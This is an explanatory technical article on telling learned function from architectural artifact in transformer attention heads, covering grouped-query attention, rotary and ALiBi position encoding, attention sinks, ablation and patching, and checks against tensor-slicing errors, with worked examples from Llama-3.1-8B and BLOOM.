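# Telling learned function from architectural artifact in attention-head interpretability

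## Background: how attention heads are built and what a claim of function says

An attention head is a small part of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads these vectors and adds to them. Only attention heads carry information from one token's vector to another's, so people studying how a model works often start with them. A head's attention weights can also be plotted as a grid showing how much each token draws on each earlier one, and many of these grids look meaningful. One head seems to pick out the previous word every time, and another seems to link verbs to their objects.

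Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, has identified and named many attention heads by their apparent functions. But a transformer's design can also produce patterns that look like learned specialisation. Some heads share components with their neighbours, position information enters through fixed coordinates, and an analyst must know the order in which a file stores weights to split them into heads correctly. Distinguishing the effects of these design choices from learned specialisation requires a fairly exact idea of what a head computes.

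### What a head computes

Take the token at position $i$, with residual-stream vector $x_i$. The head multiplies $x_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It scores every visible token $j$ by the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key. A function called softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one:

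$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})},\qquad \text{out}_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d$ is the head width and $W_O$ is the output projection, which maps the weighted average of values to a vector that can be added to the residual stream. The limit $j\le i$ is the causal mask, which restricts each token's attention to itself and earlier tokens. With three visible tokens and scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets about 79% of the weight and the other two split the rest. The weights always sum to 1, even when no earlier token is useful.

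*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explicitly separates an attention head's computation into two parts. Queries and keys determine where the head reads from, while values and the output projection determine what it takes from there and what it writes. McCormick (2025), commenting on that framework, finds it clearer to group the output matrix with the values, although in practice the code applies it last. A plot of attention weights shows only where a head reads from. Two heads with the same plot can write quite different things, and a head with a striking plot writes almost nothing if the values it reads are tiny.

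Elhage and colleagues also showed that an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. Most code stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix, but this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and summing the products. It therefore makes sense to ask what one head writes, though other heads may write the same thing.

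### Heads that share keys and values

In the original design, multi-head attention (MHA), every query head has its own KV head (its own keys and values). This slows text generation, because the hardware must reload all the stored keys and values for each new token. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, proposed grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several query heads share one KV head. They converted a large multi-head model by averaging its KV heads down to eight and training it a little further. The converted model had an average benchmark score of 47.1, against 47.2 for the original, and took 0.28 seconds per sample instead of 1.51. The grouping therefore exists to reduce memory traffic, and nobody chose which heads to group based on what they do.

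If heads are numbered from zero and $r$ query heads share each KV head, query head $i$ uses KV head $\lfloor i/r\rfloor$, provided the file stores the heads in the usual order. The query heads in one layer that share a KV head form a KV group.

Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B is a convenient running example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 32 query heads and 8 KV heads per layer. Rao (2026), in *Sensitivity-Positional Co-Localization in GQA Transformers*, lists 32 layers, a residual stream width of 4,096, and a head width of 128. Each KV head therefore serves $r=4$ query heads. Query heads 0 to 3 use KV head 0, and query head 14 uses KV head $\lfloor 14/4\rfloor = 3$, along with heads 12, 13 and 15. The whole model has 1,024 query heads and 256 KV heads.

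Heads 12 to 15 have their own queries, attention weights and slices of the output projection, but they all average the same value vectors, so none of them can carry anything that the shared value projection didn't extract. This sharing also complicates interventions. *Weight Patching* (2026), a study that swaps parameters between models head by head, reports that slicing is more direct in Llama-2-13B, an MHA model, than in Llama-3.1-8B, where it has to be adapted to the shared KV heads. Editing one KV head in Llama-3.1-8B changes the input of four query heads. By Rao's count, a single number that rescales the position encoding of one KV head affects 4 × 128 = 512 attention dimensions.

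### Two ways of encoding position

A plain dot product between a query and a key takes no account of how far apart the two tokens are. Rotary encoding (RoPE), which Llama uses, supplies the distance by rotation. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and turns each rotary pair through an angle proportional to the token's position, at a frequency that the designers fixed. In the notation of Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, slightly adapted, pair $p$ contributes this much to the dot product of a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$:

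$$\|q^{(p)}\|\,\|k^{(p)}\|\cos\big(\phi_p+(m-n)\,\theta_p\big),\qquad \theta_p=b^{-2p/d}$$

where $\phi_p$ is the angle from key to query before any rotation and $b$ is a constant called the base. Only the distance $m-n$ enters. Llama-3.1-8B has $b=500{,}000$ and $d=128$, hence 64 pairs. The fastest turns one radian per token and comes full circle about every six tokens; the slowest would need some 2.6 million. Training can put a head's large numbers in any of these pairs, but it can't change how fast a pair turns. Values get no rotation at all.

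ALiBi (attention with linear biases) is simpler. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, subtract a penalty from each score that grows with distance:

$$s_{ij}=q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\;-\;m_h\,(i-j)$$

The ALiBi slope $m_h$ depends on the head's index and stays fixed during training. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. For a token ten places back, the first head subtracts 5 from the attention score, which multiplies the token's weight before normalisation by 0.007. The last head subtracts 0.04, which multiplies it by 0.96. The architecture therefore biases the first head towards nearby tokens, though learned queries and keys can counteract the penalty.

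### Attention sinks

Many heads put most of their weight on one token, usually the first, whatever that token is. This pattern is called an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, about 46% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B qualify, and 78% in the largest model of the same family.

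Part of this comes from the mask. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes, every later token can read the first one, while the first can read only itself. Suppose a head learned nothing and spread its attention evenly over the visible tokens in a 100-token prompt. The first token would collect 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or 5.2 units of attention, and the fiftieth only 0.7. A chart of attention received would therefore show a sevenfold preference for the first token without any training. But 5.2 units over 100 tokens is an average weight of only 0.05, far below the 0.8. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) attributes the rest to the first token's keys, which are short but point in nearly the same direction as later queries, and so act like a constant bonus to its attention score. This can happen even when the first token is not a special start-of-text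 marker.

### From a pattern to a claim of function

Calling query head 14 a "previous-token head" could mean that it puts most of its weight on the previous token, that it copies something from there, or that the model relies on the copy for some behaviour. A picture of its attention weights supports only the first reading. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the evidence for caution. Researchers have substituted very different attention weights without changing a model's predictions, and the heads with the highest average weights have often not been the ones that mattered most to performance. An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it matches what a person expects, without being faithful to what the model does.

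Often the claim covers several heads at once. A circuit is a set of components claimed to carry out a particular behaviour together, for instance one head that marks a repeated name and another that copies the name left over. (Confusingly, the literature also speaks of the "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" of a single head, meaning the reading and writing halves described above.)

Testing such a claim means intervening in the model. In ablation, researchers replace a component's output with zero, its average over a dataset, or some other value, and measure how much worse the model performs. Using zero can push later layers into states that never occur in normal use; using the average reduces that risk. Kadem and Zheng point out a harder problem. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, but removing both does severe damage. A small effect from ablating one head is therefore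 weak evidence that the head has no function.

Activation patching uses a more natural replacement. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the analyst prepares a clean prompt and a minimally edited one with a different right answer. The model then runs on the clean prompt, but with one head's output taken from the edited run. Analysts usually measure the effect by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for the alternative. If patching lowers this difference from 3.0 to 1.2, the head was passing on much of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. A drop to only 2.9 would suggest that it wasn't, or that other heads were passing on the same information.

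### Four verdicts on a pattern

An apparent specialisation can turn out to be one of four things. Some invented findings about Llama-3.1-8B show how they differ.

An analyst reports that query head 9 has the largest queries in every one of the 32 layers. The query projection outputs 4,096 numbers per token, with the first 128 for head 0, the next 128 for head 1, and so on. The analyst's code has instead assigned the numbers to the heads one at a time in rotation, so each supposed head holds four coordinates from every real head. If a coordinate is large in all the real heads, those large values all land in the same supposed head. This is a *readout error*, a pattern that exists only because somebody sliced, ordered or labelled the tensor wrongly. The analyst can catch it by rebuilding the layer's attention output from the slices and comparing it with the model's own output. If the two disagree,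 the finding can't be relied on.

After fixing the slicing, the analyst compares the keys that each of the 32 query heads reads and finds eight clusters of four, identical within each cluster. These clusters are the KV groups, which are set by the architecture rather than learned. A copy of the architecture filled with random numbers shows the same eight clusters. A *built-in pattern* is one that the architecture produces whatever the model has learned, and the random copy is the natural test for it. The test is less informative when a pattern is missing from the random copy, because the architecture may still have influenced what training produced even though the pattern isn't built in.

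Suppose next that query head 21 in an early layer attends to the previous token, and that nearly all the length of its queries and keys is in the fastest rotary pairs. The random copy shows neither pattern. Patching the head's output damages the model's ability to continue a repeated phrase. The model has learned this function and uses it, but rotary encoding determined which coordinates could perform it, because only fast pairs sharply distinguish one token back from two back. This is an *architecture-shaped function*. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) found similar heads in Google's Gemma 7B, which attend by position alone and rely on the highest frequencies.

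The last candidate is a head that attends from a closing bracket to the matching opening bracket, at any distance and through any nesting. Patching it changes which bracket the model predicts. To distinguish this case from the previous one, researchers would retrain the model with a different position encoding, or without shared KV heads, and check whether the pattern moves, changes form or disappears. If the bracket head still appears, with no fixed head number or coordinates, it is a *learned function that the architecture does not explain*. Retraining a model of this size takes a lot of compute, so in practice researchers compare existing models, which also differ in many other ways, or train small ones. The conclusion also applies only to the architectural features that researchers have varied.

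### Why an architectural cause does not settle the function

The third verdict is the easiest to get wrong, because someone who finds an architectural cause may write "artifact" and look no further. Attention sinks are an example of a case where this would miss something.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, studied a task in which a model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. In a single attention layer, the weights at each position must add up to one, even when there is no trigger and the output should be zero. If the layer puts that weight on ordinary tokens, their values must be close to zero, which leaves nothing to average when the trigger does appear. The layer can avoid this by using the start token as a sink, giving it nearly all the weight and a value close to zero.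 Ran-Milo proved that any single-layer softmax model with small enough error must do this at every non-trigger position, with probability as close to one as desired. For deeper models, Ran-Milo proved only that a sink must occur in some layer at some position.

The same paper replaces softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't require the weights to sum to one. A head can then switch off by giving every token zero weight. Small models trained this way solved the task without forming a sink. So the normalisation causes the sink, and the sink functions as an off switch.

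The task is synthetic, but heads in large models behave similarly. In their paper on first-token attention, Barbero and colleagues examine a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that activates when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. The start token's value vector is the shortest of those they plot. Their training runs also show that the architecture alone doesn't produce sinks. Models of about 120 million parameters developed almost none when trained on 128-token contexts and many when trained on longer ones, with comparable validation loss.

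Other evidence is harder to interpret. In models trained with a start token always in first place, removing the token at test time reduced the share of sink heads from 91% to almost zero and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The experiment can't separate the effect of losing the sink from the effect of giving the model a kind of input it never saw in training. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes adding a trainable sink to give heads another place to put spare attention. Some heads used it, but in others the first token still received most of the sink attention. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since a model with an alternative outlet doesn't have to use it, but it means the need for an outlet can't by itself explain why a given head attends to the first token.

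Ran-Milo cites earlier work on a head in Llama-2-7B that shows varied attention patterns on code but attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia text. An analyst who ablated that head using only Wikipedia prompts could easily miss its function and conclude that it does nothing.

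## Checking that the tensor has been read correctly

A readout error is the easiest explanation to rule out, since the check needs no retraining and no second model. The check also has to come first, because ablating an incorrectly sliced head precisely measures the effect of removing something that isn't a head. The main concern is errors that leave every shape correct, because the code still runs and plots the wrong numbers. For example, code that expects 32 heads will stop with an error message if it gets 6, but not if it gets 32 incorrect slices.

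### One matrix for queries, keys and values

For speed, many models compute queries, keys and values with a single fused matrix, but model families arrange the parts differently. TransformerLens, an open-source library for inspecting language models, has an adapter for each family, so the documentation of its *supported_architectures* package also serves as a catalogue of layouts. GPT-2's fused matrix splits into equal thirds for queries, keys and values. GPTBigCode, a close relative, shares one KV head across all its query heads. With 16 query heads of width 128, its output would hold 2,048 query numbers, 128 key numbers and 128 value numbers. Splitting those 2,304 numbers into thirds gives 768 each, so code written for 16 × 128 query numbers fails immediately.

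CodeGen's layout is more dangerous. Its matrix has four partitions, which follow a scheme for splitting a model across devices, and each partition holds queries, then values, then keys. If the model were only 8 wide, the 24 rows would run Q0 Q1 V0 V1 K0 K1, then Q2 Q3 V2 V3 K2 K3, and so on. Cutting them into thirds for queries, keys and values produces blocks of the right size, but the "query" block contains four query rows, two value rows and two key rows, and the "key" block contains only two key rows. According to a comment in TransformerLens' *codegen_attention.py* (2026), there is "no sensible default" for this split, so the caller has to specify it.

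With InternLM2, the problem arises one step later, during folding. Researchers often fold a normalisation layer into the next matrix, multiplying the layer's learned scale into the matrix's weights so that they can read the matrix on its own. The standard folding routine in TransformerLens looks for separate query, key and value matrices, but InternLM2 interleaves all three in one, so the routine "would silently skip attn", according to the documentation. The adapter avoids this by doing the folding itself. A custom script without that workaround could compare folded heads in one model with unfolded heads in another.

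### From a flat vector to heads and back

The invented analyst in the background section assigned coordinates to heads one at a time, in rotation. Another easy mistake is to mishandle the token axis. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's queries have shape $T$ × 4,096. The code should split this into $T$ × 32 × 128 and then swap the first two axes. Reshaping directly to 32 × $T$ × 128 also runs without an error at any prompt length, but on a 32-token prompt, the slice labelled "head 9" holds all 32 heads' queries for token 9.

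A GQA model has fewer KV heads than query heads, and code can confuse the two counts. Hugging Face's Transformers library once had this bug in a function that strips padding. According to the commit *Fix num_heads in _upad_input*, the variable `num_heads` held the number of KV heads, but the code used it to reshape the queries. The two counts are equal in an MHA model, so a test on such a model can't catch the mistake.

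TransformerLens' *abstract_attention.py* (2026) stores each head's slice of the output projection as a separate $d$ × (model width) matrix and joins the slices when it needs the full matrix. In the usual storage format, where rows are outputs and columns are inputs, head 14 of Llama-3.1-8B corresponds to columns 1,792 to 1,919. GPT-2 stores its matrices transposed, so each head corresponds to a block of rows. Llama's output projection is square, 4,096 by 4,096, so taking rows by mistake still gives a slice of the right shape, but that slice describes what all 32 heads together write to 128 coordinates of the residual stream.

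The same hook name can also refer to different tensors in different versions of a library. (A hook is a point in the computation where a researcher can read or change an intermediate value.) In the older TransformerLens code, `hook_result` gives each head's separate contribution, with one axis for heads. For the newer interface, TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `hook_result` as an alias for the whole layer's output, which has no head axis. Suppose an old ablation script sets index 14 on the third axis to zero. This removes head 14 when the tensor has the old shape, but with the new shape it removes coordinate 14 of the layer's output and leaves every head almost intact. The analyst may then conclude that head 14 doesn't matter.

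### Repeating each KV head in place

Before a GQA model can compute scores, its code has to match the few KV heads to the many query heads. The common libraries do this correctly by repeating each KV head consecutively. TransformerLens' *grouped_query_attention.py* (2026) uses `repeat_interleave`. Hugging Face's *update gqa impl* copies the Llama version of the same step, and its documentation gives `repeat_interleave` as the equivalent. PyTorch's own implementation, announced in *Added Grouped Query Attention to scaled_dot_product_attention API*, also uses it. The easy mistake is to tile instead, repeating the whole set of KV heads in sequence, which returns a tensor of the same shape.

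With 8 query heads and 2 KV heads, they assign keys as follows:

| Query head | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV head, each repeated in place (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| KV head, whole set tiled (wrong) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The true KV groups are heads 0–3 and heads 4–7. Tiling makes heads 0, 2, 4 and 6 seem to share keys, and likewise heads 1, 3, 5 and 7. A plot of key similarity between heads then shows a checkerboard instead of two solid blocks. An analyst could easily report that even-numbered and odd-numbered heads have specialised in different things, and would find the same pattern in every layer because the code makes the same mistake in each one.

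In this small example, half the heads (0, 2, 5 and 7) still get the right keys. In Llama-3.1-8B, only heads 0, 10, 21 and 31 do.

Even with correct expansion, the same index can refer to different heads. For Llama-3.1-8B, TransformerLens expands the key weights to 32 entries, but its hook for key activations gives 8 unless the user turns on a setting that ungroups them. A comment in the code labels the axis `head_index` in both cases. By default, entry 3 of the weights belongs to query head 3, while entry 3 of the activations is KV head 3, which serves query heads 12 to 15.

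### Two rotary layouts and one double band

Rotary encoding rotates coordinates in pairs, and there are two conventions for pairing them. If $r$ is the number of rotary coordinates in a head, the adjacent layout pairs $(2i, 2i+1)$ and the split-half layout pairs $(i, i+r/2)$. GPT-J uses the first and GPT-NeoX the second. A developer's note in the TransformerLens source reads "I have absolutely no clue why, it should be completely equivalent". The layouts are equivalent for the model, since training can use either equally well, but the difference matters when reporting coordinate numbers because the same coordinate has a different partner in each layout.

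A forum question by the user reminisce, *Is LLaMA rotary embedding implementation correct?*, shows how this can look like a bug. Rotating a vector $x$ means computing $x\cos\theta + \tilde{x}\sin\theta$, where $\tilde{x}$ is $x$ with the members of each pair swapped and one sign in each pair flipped. For the query (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6), reminisce expected $\tilde{x}$ to be (−2, 1, −4, 3, −6, 5), as in the adjacent layout, but the Llama code in Transformers returned (−4, −5, −6, 1, 2, 3).

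The code was right, because the conversion script had already reordered the weights. Another forum thread, *Why llama weight in huggingface need to do permute on wq/wk*, quotes the function that does this. Within each head, it moves the even-numbered rows (counting from zero) to the front and the odd-numbered rows to the back, for queries and keys only. Reminisce's query would then be (1, 3, 5, 2, 4, 6), and the split-half code would return (−2, −4, −6, 1, 3, 5). These are the expected numbers in the new order, and the keys are reordered the same way, so every dot product is unchanged.

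For Llama-3.1-8B, with 128 rotary coordinates per head, the same reordering moves coordinate 1 in Meta's original file to coordinate 64 in the Hugging Face version, but leaves the value coordinates in their original order. Two papers could therefore give different coordinate numbers for the same feature of the same model. Knowing the library isn't enough to determine the order, because Cohere's models are also loaded through Transformers but, according to TransformerLens, repeat each rotary frequency for neighbouring coordinates. MaxText, Google's training library, includes functions to convert Llama 3's coordinate order in both directions.

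Skipping the reordering can break a model. One conversion path in llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, skipped it, and the fix, *convert : apply Q/K RoPE permutation in NVFP4 repack path*, reports scrambled heads and gibberish output. An analyst who pairs the wrong coordinates in a plotting script would see no such sign of the error, because the model still runs correctly.

The layout also determines how many bands a plot shows. Jonasson plotted the largest absolute value of each query and key coordinate across all the layers of Phi-1, a small Microsoft model, and found two separate bands of large values. In Phi-1 the first 32 of a head's 64 coordinates rotate, and Jonasson used the split-half layout, which places the members of a pair 16 coordinates apart. The bands centre on coordinates 12 and 28, which together form pair 12, so both bands reflect the same frequency. In the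 adjacent layout the same pair would occupy coordinates 24 and 25, and the plot would show one band. The large values are real (a later section discusses why they grow), but the gap between the bands comes from the storage layout.

Comparing models takes the same care. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has heads of width 192 in which only the last 64 coordinates rotate, in adjacent pairs. Jonasson reordered its activations to match Phi-1's layout before comparing the two. For example, pair 25 moves from coordinates 178 and 179 to coordinates 25 and 57. Without this reordering, a slow frequency would look like a single band near the end of the head in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and a double band nearer the start in Phi-1.

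It also matters whether the plot uses queries from before or after rotation. Jonasson used queries from before rotation. Pair 12 in Phi-1 rotates by 0.001 radians per token, so after a quarter turn, at token 1,571, a large value that started in coordinate 12 has moved to coordinate 28. Rotation doesn't change the pair's length, so the length is safer to report than either coordinate alone.

### Recomputing the attention weights

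The most useful single test is to recompute a layer's attention weights from its queries and keys and compare them with the model's own. This involves rotating the queries and keys, matching KV heads to query heads, computing the scaled dot products, and applying the mask and the softmax. The analysis passes if the weights for every head agree to about four decimal places in 32-bit arithmetic. They don't have to match exactly, since even two correct implementations round differently.

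The details vary by model. In TransformerLens, `hook_q` captures queries before rotation and before the extra normalisation that some models apply to queries and keys, while `hook_rot_q` captures them after both. Some models pass the scores through a tanh function, and others divide them by the layer number. Gemma 3 has a rotary base of 10,000 in its local layers, which attend only to nearby tokens, and 1 million in its global ones, so a match in a local layer doesn't show that a global layer has been read correctly. The library's own component tests for Gemma 3 use the local setting throughout, which its documentation calls an acceptable tradeoff. Llama-3.1 slows its lowest frequencies by a fixed rule, so the plain formula for $\theta_p$ is slightly wrong for it. The pairs with those frequencies barely rotate over 20 tokens at either speed, so only a long prompt would show the difference.

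Some comparisons pass even when the tensor has been read incorrectly. Head 0, the natural one to check first, gets the right keys even under tiling. A token's score with itself is correct under either rotary layout, because the query and the key rotate by the same amount. If a head puts 99% of its weight on an attention sink, the remaining weights are so small that large relative errors in them disappear in rounding. Comparing the scores before softmax, for all heads and for pairs of distant tokens, avoids these problems.

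Attention weights don't involve the values or the output projection, so the rebuild should continue to the layer's output. It also has to start from the queries and keys. If an analyst instead starts from the model's stored weighted averages of values, cuts them into "heads", multiplies each by the matching slice of the output projection and adds the results, the total will be right for *any* division of the 4,096 coordinates, because the division only changes the order in which the same terms are added.

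### Moving whole heads

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a layer adds up its heads' contributions, so the order of the heads shouldn't affect the result. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) states that a multi-head attention layer computes the same function if the query, key, value and output blocks all move together. An analyst can therefore test whether they have found the head boundaries by swapping two heads in all four projections (and any biases), running the model, and checking that its outputs match the original outputs up to rounding. Swapping only the queries then serves as a control. If the output still doesn't change, the edit probably never reached the model.

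GQA permits fewer reorderings. In the example with 8 query heads and 2 KV heads, the two KV groups can be swapped whole, and query heads can be reordered within a group if their output slices move with them. That allows 2 × 24 × 24 = 1,152 of the 40,320 possible orders. Swapping only heads 3 and 4 gives each of them the other group's keys and values, so the output should change. An analyst who assumes the tiled grouping will expect heads 0 and 4 to be interchangeable, and the test will fail. In ALiBi models, the slopes must also move with the heads, because ALiBi assigns them by head number.

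Losing track of which coordinates belong to which head has caused errors in published work. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, examined an earlier method by Kofinas and colleagues for feeding one network's weights to another. The method didn't record which head each coordinate belonged to, so it treated some rearrangements that mix coordinates across heads as harmless, even though they change what the network computes.

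This test can also miss a wrong slicing. GPT-2 Medium, for example, has 16 heads of width 64 and no rotary encoding. Suppose the analyst again assigns the coordinates to heads one at a time in rotation, so that each supposed head mixes coordinates from all the real ones. Swapping two supposed heads then only reorders coordinates within each real head, identically in all four projections, so the output stays the same. In a rotary model, the wrong slicing would normally fail the test because the swapped coordinates rotate at different speeds. For models without rotary encoding, the analyst therefore has to rely on the recomputed attention weights.

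### Rotating a single pair

The last test checks the rotary layout on its own. It takes a query and a key that are zero except in the two coordinates that supposedly form a pair, and applies the rotation at various positions. The rotated vectors should stay zero in all other coordinates. The score should be the same at positions 11 and 10 as at positions 1 and 0, since the distance is the same, and it should vary with distance as a single cosine at the expected frequency.

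Checking only the second condition isn't enough. If the model pairs coordinates 0 and 2 but the analyst assumes it pairs 0 and 1, the model's rotation still gives scores that depend only on distance. But those scores are the sum of two cosines at different frequencies, and the rotated vectors have nonzero values in coordinates that should have stayed at zero.

The second condition does catch a rotation that mixes the two conventions. Suppose a head has width 4 and frequencies 1 and 0.01, and the code lists its angles in adjacent order but swaps coordinates in split-half order. For a query and key that both equal (1, 0, 0, 0) before rotation, the unscaled score at positions 1 and 0 is 0.54, which happens to be correct. At positions 11 and 10 the score should be the same, because the offset is the same, but it is 0.007.

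The query and key vectors have to stay fixed before rotation, because moving a word along in a real prompt changes its context and therefore its query and key, so the scores will shift even if the layout is right. The test should also use the sines and cosines stored in the loaded model. According to TransformerLens, loading Baichuan-7B, a Chinese open-weight model, under version 5 of Transformers leaves garbage in the model's cached rotary tables, which TransformerLens has to recompute. An analyst who tests the formula on freshly computed values would miss this problem.

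## What a head number or a layer number can mean

Once the tensor has passed these checks, "head 14 of layer 20" refers to a definite part of the model. Papers often also report that a behaviour occurs in heads with certain numbers, or in certain layers. In most models a pattern in the head numbers would be very surprising, because the architecture treats all the heads in a layer alike. Layer numbers are more informative, though some patterns in them may only reflect how the designers arranged the layers.

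### Why the order of heads is arbitrary

The test of swapping whole heads works because a layer adds up its heads' outputs, so their order doesn't matter. This still holds with rotary encoding, which normally applies the same rotation to every head in a layer.

*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) shows that there are essentially two ways to change a multi-head layer's weights without changing its output. Whole heads can be swapped, and the matrices inside a head can be changed in ways that cancel out, such as a change to the key matrix that offsets a change to the query matrix. Mixing coordinates between heads is not one of these ways. In a numerical check by Kozyra and Bronstein, swapping two complete heads left the output of their network, which takes a model's weights as input, unchanged to within $10^{-16}$, while swapping a single coordinate between heads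 changed the attention output.

Training doesn't normally give a head's number any meaning. If all heads in a layer start from the same random distribution and follow the same update rule, every ordering of the trained heads is equally likely. A previous-token head that turns up as head 14 could just as well have been head 2. If previous-token heads turned up as head 14 in layer after layer, that would suggest a readout error or something in the model that treats heads differently by number.

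Under GQA, a head's number carries a little information, because any reordering has to keep each KV group together. *VFold* (2026), a method for compressing stored values, follows this rule when it reorders KV heads. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rule allows $8!\times(4!)^8$ orders per layer, about $4\times10^{15}$, out of the $3\times10^{35}$ ways to order 32 heads. The numbers 12 to 15 therefore show that these four heads share keys and values, but not how the group differs from heads 0 to 3.

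Head numbers therefore shouldn't match across models, and they don't. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B with Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. It gave each head a score, computed from its attention, that earlier work had used to detect hallucinations. At layer 30, head 13, the score was near its maximum in Llama and close to zero in Mistral. Across all 1,024 positions, the correlation between the two models' scores was 0.04. If the heads had only been shuffled within layers, similar layer averages would still have produced some correlation, so even the layer numbers hardly corresponded for this score.

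Comparing heads between models therefore means matching them by what they compute rather than by their numbers. Li and Shen rotate one model's residual stream to fit the other's, then pair the heads whose query-key products and value-output products are most alike. They test the alignment by averaging the two models' weights in various proportions and measuring how far the loss rises above the original models' loss. For two 160-million-parameter Pythia models, the rise was 6.28 without any matching and 6.04 after matching alone. It fell to 0.18 when they kept the same head pairs but also learned transformations of the residual stream and of the coordinates inside each head.

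Someone may also have sorted the heads after training. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026), a method for processing long prompts faster, reorders the weights so that the heads reading the whole prompt form one contiguous slice and those reading only recent tokens form another. Anyone who analysed the reordered weights without knowing their history would find long-range heads at consecutive numbers in every layer. Those heads would really be long-range, but their consecutive numbering would be a result of the reordering.

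### The slopes in BLOOM

ALiBi is the main exception, because it assigns each head number its own penalty for distance. For $H$ heads numbered from zero, Press and colleagues set

$$m_h=2^{-8(h+1)/H}$$

and used the same slopes in every layer. They chose this schedule after trying around ten sets by hand, and found that even random slopes sometimes worked well.

Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, ran a diagnostic prompt through four models from BLOOM, a family of open multilingual models that use ALiBi. Schallon classed a head as collapsed if it gave more than half its attention, averaged over positions, to the first token. Between 31% and 44% of heads met this threshold. They clustered in heads 9 to 15 of the two models with 16 heads per layer, and in heads 20 or 21 to 30 of the two with 32.

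The clustering is far too strong to be chance. In BLOOM-1b7, 139 of the 384 heads (36%) collapsed. Schallon's first round of repairs targeted 108 (86%) of the 126 heads numbered 9 to 15 in layers 5 to 22. That leaves 31 collapsed heads among the other 258, about 12%.

The band covers roughly the same slopes in each model. Head 9 of 16 has a slope of $2^{-5}$, or 0.031, and head 20 of 32 has $2^{-5.25}$, or 0.026. In a 32-head model, head 9 has a slope of 0.177 and lies well outside the band. The permutation argument also supports slope as the common factor, because the slope is the only thing in the attention formula that depends on a head's number. The fit isn't perfect. Schallon's table leaves head 31 of 32 out of the band, although it has the same slope as head 15 of 16 (0.0039) and the text describes the band as running to the highest number.

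ALiBi models whose number of heads isn't a power of two would make a better test. For these models, the code in common use takes the slopes for the next lower power of two and appends more from a finer schedule, starting again at the steep end. In a 40-head model such as Baichuan-13B, heads 20 to 31 have slopes from 0.026 down to 0.0039, while heads 32 to 39 have slopes from 0.92 down to 0.27. If slope explains the pattern, first-token heads should be common among heads 20 to 31 and rare among the last eight. If the band of first-token heads continued to head 39, it would need another explanation.

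### Steep slopes or shallow ones

Schallon attributes the collapse to the heads with the steepest ALiBi distance penalties, but the paper's own slope table shows that the collapsed heads have the shallowest ones. Head 0 has a slope of 0.7071 and head 15 has a slope of 0.0039. For a token 100 places back, ALiBi therefore subtracts 71 from the score in head 0 and 0.39 in head 15.

In ALiBi the penalty grows with the distance between the query and the key, so for any later query the first token has the largest penalty. Schallon's proposed mechanism instead relies on position 0 having a penalty of zero, so that even head 15's small penalty makes the first token consistently preferable. The confusion may come from BLOOM's code. *When Attention Goes Blind* (Schröder, Gienapp et al., 2026) explains that the code adds $m_h j$ to the score of the token at position $j$ instead of subtracting $m_h(i-j)$.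 Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax weights, so the two forms give identical weights. For head 15 and a query at position 100, the code adds 0 to token 0's score and 0.39 to token 100's, while the subtracted form takes away 0.39 and 0, so both leave the first token 0.39 behind.

A simpler reading is that shallow slopes permit first-token attention, which steep slopes prevent. For the first token to get as much weight as the current one at a distance of 100, its learned query-key score must be higher by 71 in head 0, by 3.1 in head 9 and by 0.39 in head 15. Experiments on attention sinks suggest that heads benefit from having somewhere to put spare attention. If so, only heads with shallow slopes can easily use the first token for this, though a steep head can use the current token instead.

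The slopes alone don't produce the band. With equal query-key scores and a 100-token prompt, the first token would receive an average of 1.6% of head 0's attention and 5.0% of head 15's. The difference is in the right direction, but both figures are far below the 50% threshold. So training produced the first-token attention, and the slopes influenced which heads developed it. This attention would count as an architecture-shaped function if BLOOM were shown to use it, and showing that requires ablation.

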